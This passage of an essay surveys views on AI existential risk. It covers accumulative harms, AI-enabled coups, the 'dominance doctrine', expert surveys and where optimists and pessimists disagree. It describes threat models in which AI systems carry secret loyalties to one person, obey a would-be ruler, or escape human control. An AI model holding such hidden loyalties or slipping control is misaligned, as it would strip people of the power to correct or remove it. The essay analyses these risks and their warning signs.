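Kulveit's account would be more convincing if wages supplied a shrinking share of national income and tax revenue, if officials almost never overruled an AI system's advice, and above all if governments tried to take back a task from AI and couldn't. It would be less convincing if wages fell but voters still got the policies they wanted.

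### Harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an "accumulative" one. She describes how manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of trust could reinforce one another. Although none of these would be fatal alone, together they could leave a society so fragile that it collapsed after a shock it would once have survived.

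Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast people repair them. Suppose that AI causes d points of damage a year to a society's ability to cope, on a scale of 100, and that the society repairs a fraction h of the existing damage each year. The damage then levels off at

d/h.

If a society suffers ten points of new damage each year and repairs half of the existing damage, the total levels off at 20. If it repairs only a tenth, the damage rises towards 100 and the society's ability to cope disappears. Shocks that also slow repairs, as a loss of trust in government might, are therefore especially dangerous.

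This calculation leaves out the fact that societies also learn from shocks. A bank that has suffered one cyberattack usually defends itself better against the next. Survivors have also rebuilt after states collapsed in the past. Unless Kasirzadeh gives a reason why recovery would become impossible this time, her account explains a terrible century better than a permanent loss.

If recovery times after attacks and failures grew longer, or failures spread more often between sectors, that would be good evidence for her view. A rising number of incidents wouldn't be enough, because people might be repairing the damage just as quickly.

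### A few people with lasting power

Superintelligence could also do what its operators wanted and still leave everyone else worse off. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how this might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. In August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed. An army of machines that obeyed one person would remove this protection. The head of a company or a government might also give AI systems a secret loyalty, which would pass into the army and the civil service as they adopted those systems.

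Amadori and colleagues call the international version of this idea the "dominance doctrine", in which the first country or company with superintelligence can disarm all the others. They note that even the winning state might become unstable internally. Most people could live long and comfortable lives with no way to remove their rulers, which might be neither a catastrophe nor a salvation for them. But a bad government might never end if its rulers never died and never needed anyone's help.

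A small group could do this only if it were far ahead of everyone else or if nobody checked its systems. Rival companies with similar models could expose or resist the attempt, and developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. Warning signs would therefore be a widening gap between leading developers, companies keeping their best models to themselves for longer, or companies refusing to let outsiders test those models for hidden loyalties.

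Experts already take this risk seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They estimated a more than 10% chance that centralization of power would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even with practical safeguards. But a catastrophic outcome in the study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than permanent rule by a few.

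### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that concern about extinction draws attention away from harms that are already here or close, such as misinformation and lost jobs. Nicholas Agar and Murilo Vilaça call such extinction threats "charismatic". The word recalls the pandas and tigers in wildlife campaigns, which can attract money that less appealing species need more. Critics also suspect that talk of extinction flatters AI companies by implying that their products are very powerful.

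Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the first charge in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about AI's existential risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured public attitudes, not how lawmakers spend their time or foundations spend their money, where there may be a real trade-off.

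Researchers also seem able to worry about several dangers at once. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 83% thought that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. If the same people rated both, at least 29% were that worried about both. Some measures, such as independent testing and limits on what AI agents can do without permission, would help with both dangers.

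The suspicion about companies is reasonable. Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious because an AI lab pays her, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech site SMARTmania. But a claim that helps a company can still be true. The leading companies now publish less, so their researchers are probably underrepresented in AI Impacts' fourth survey, and its median of 10% can't be explained as company marketing.

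### Where the sides part

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines, which differ on two questions. The first is whether AI will become powerful enough to overturn the existing economic and military order. People who think it won't hold the "replacement doctrine", which resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though some who hold it expect machines to do nearly all work. People who think it will disagree about the second question, whether anyone can control such a system. One group thinks someone can, which would lead to dominance, and the other thinks nobody can, which would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment.

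Suppose someone gives AI a 50% chance of becoming that powerful, and its operators an 80% chance of controlling it if it does. That person gives replacement 50%, dominance 40% and loss of control 10%. The 10% would match the median answer in AI Impacts' fourth survey, even though loss of control is the least likely of the three outcomes. The scheme has no separate category for a controlled superintelligence whose benefits everyone shares, which is what its supporters hope for. It also classes the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit describes as extinction, although the world might look quite normal during most of that process.

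Koçak and colleagues looked for the exact points on which guests on the Lex Fridman podcast disagreed about existential risk. They used language models to break the guests' arguments into premises, then compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. About 40% of the underlying disagreements concerned what causes what, 26% concerned forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. The figure for values may be too low, because podcast guests often leave their values unstated and the models had to infer many of them. Values also matter more when people decide how much risk to accept than when they predict what will happen.

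Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and good systems to block bad ones, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. They disagree most about whether people could recover from a serious failure. Hugging Face recovered from the July attack within days, as LeCun would expect, but a single irreversible failure would be enough to cause the catastrophe Yampolskiy fears.
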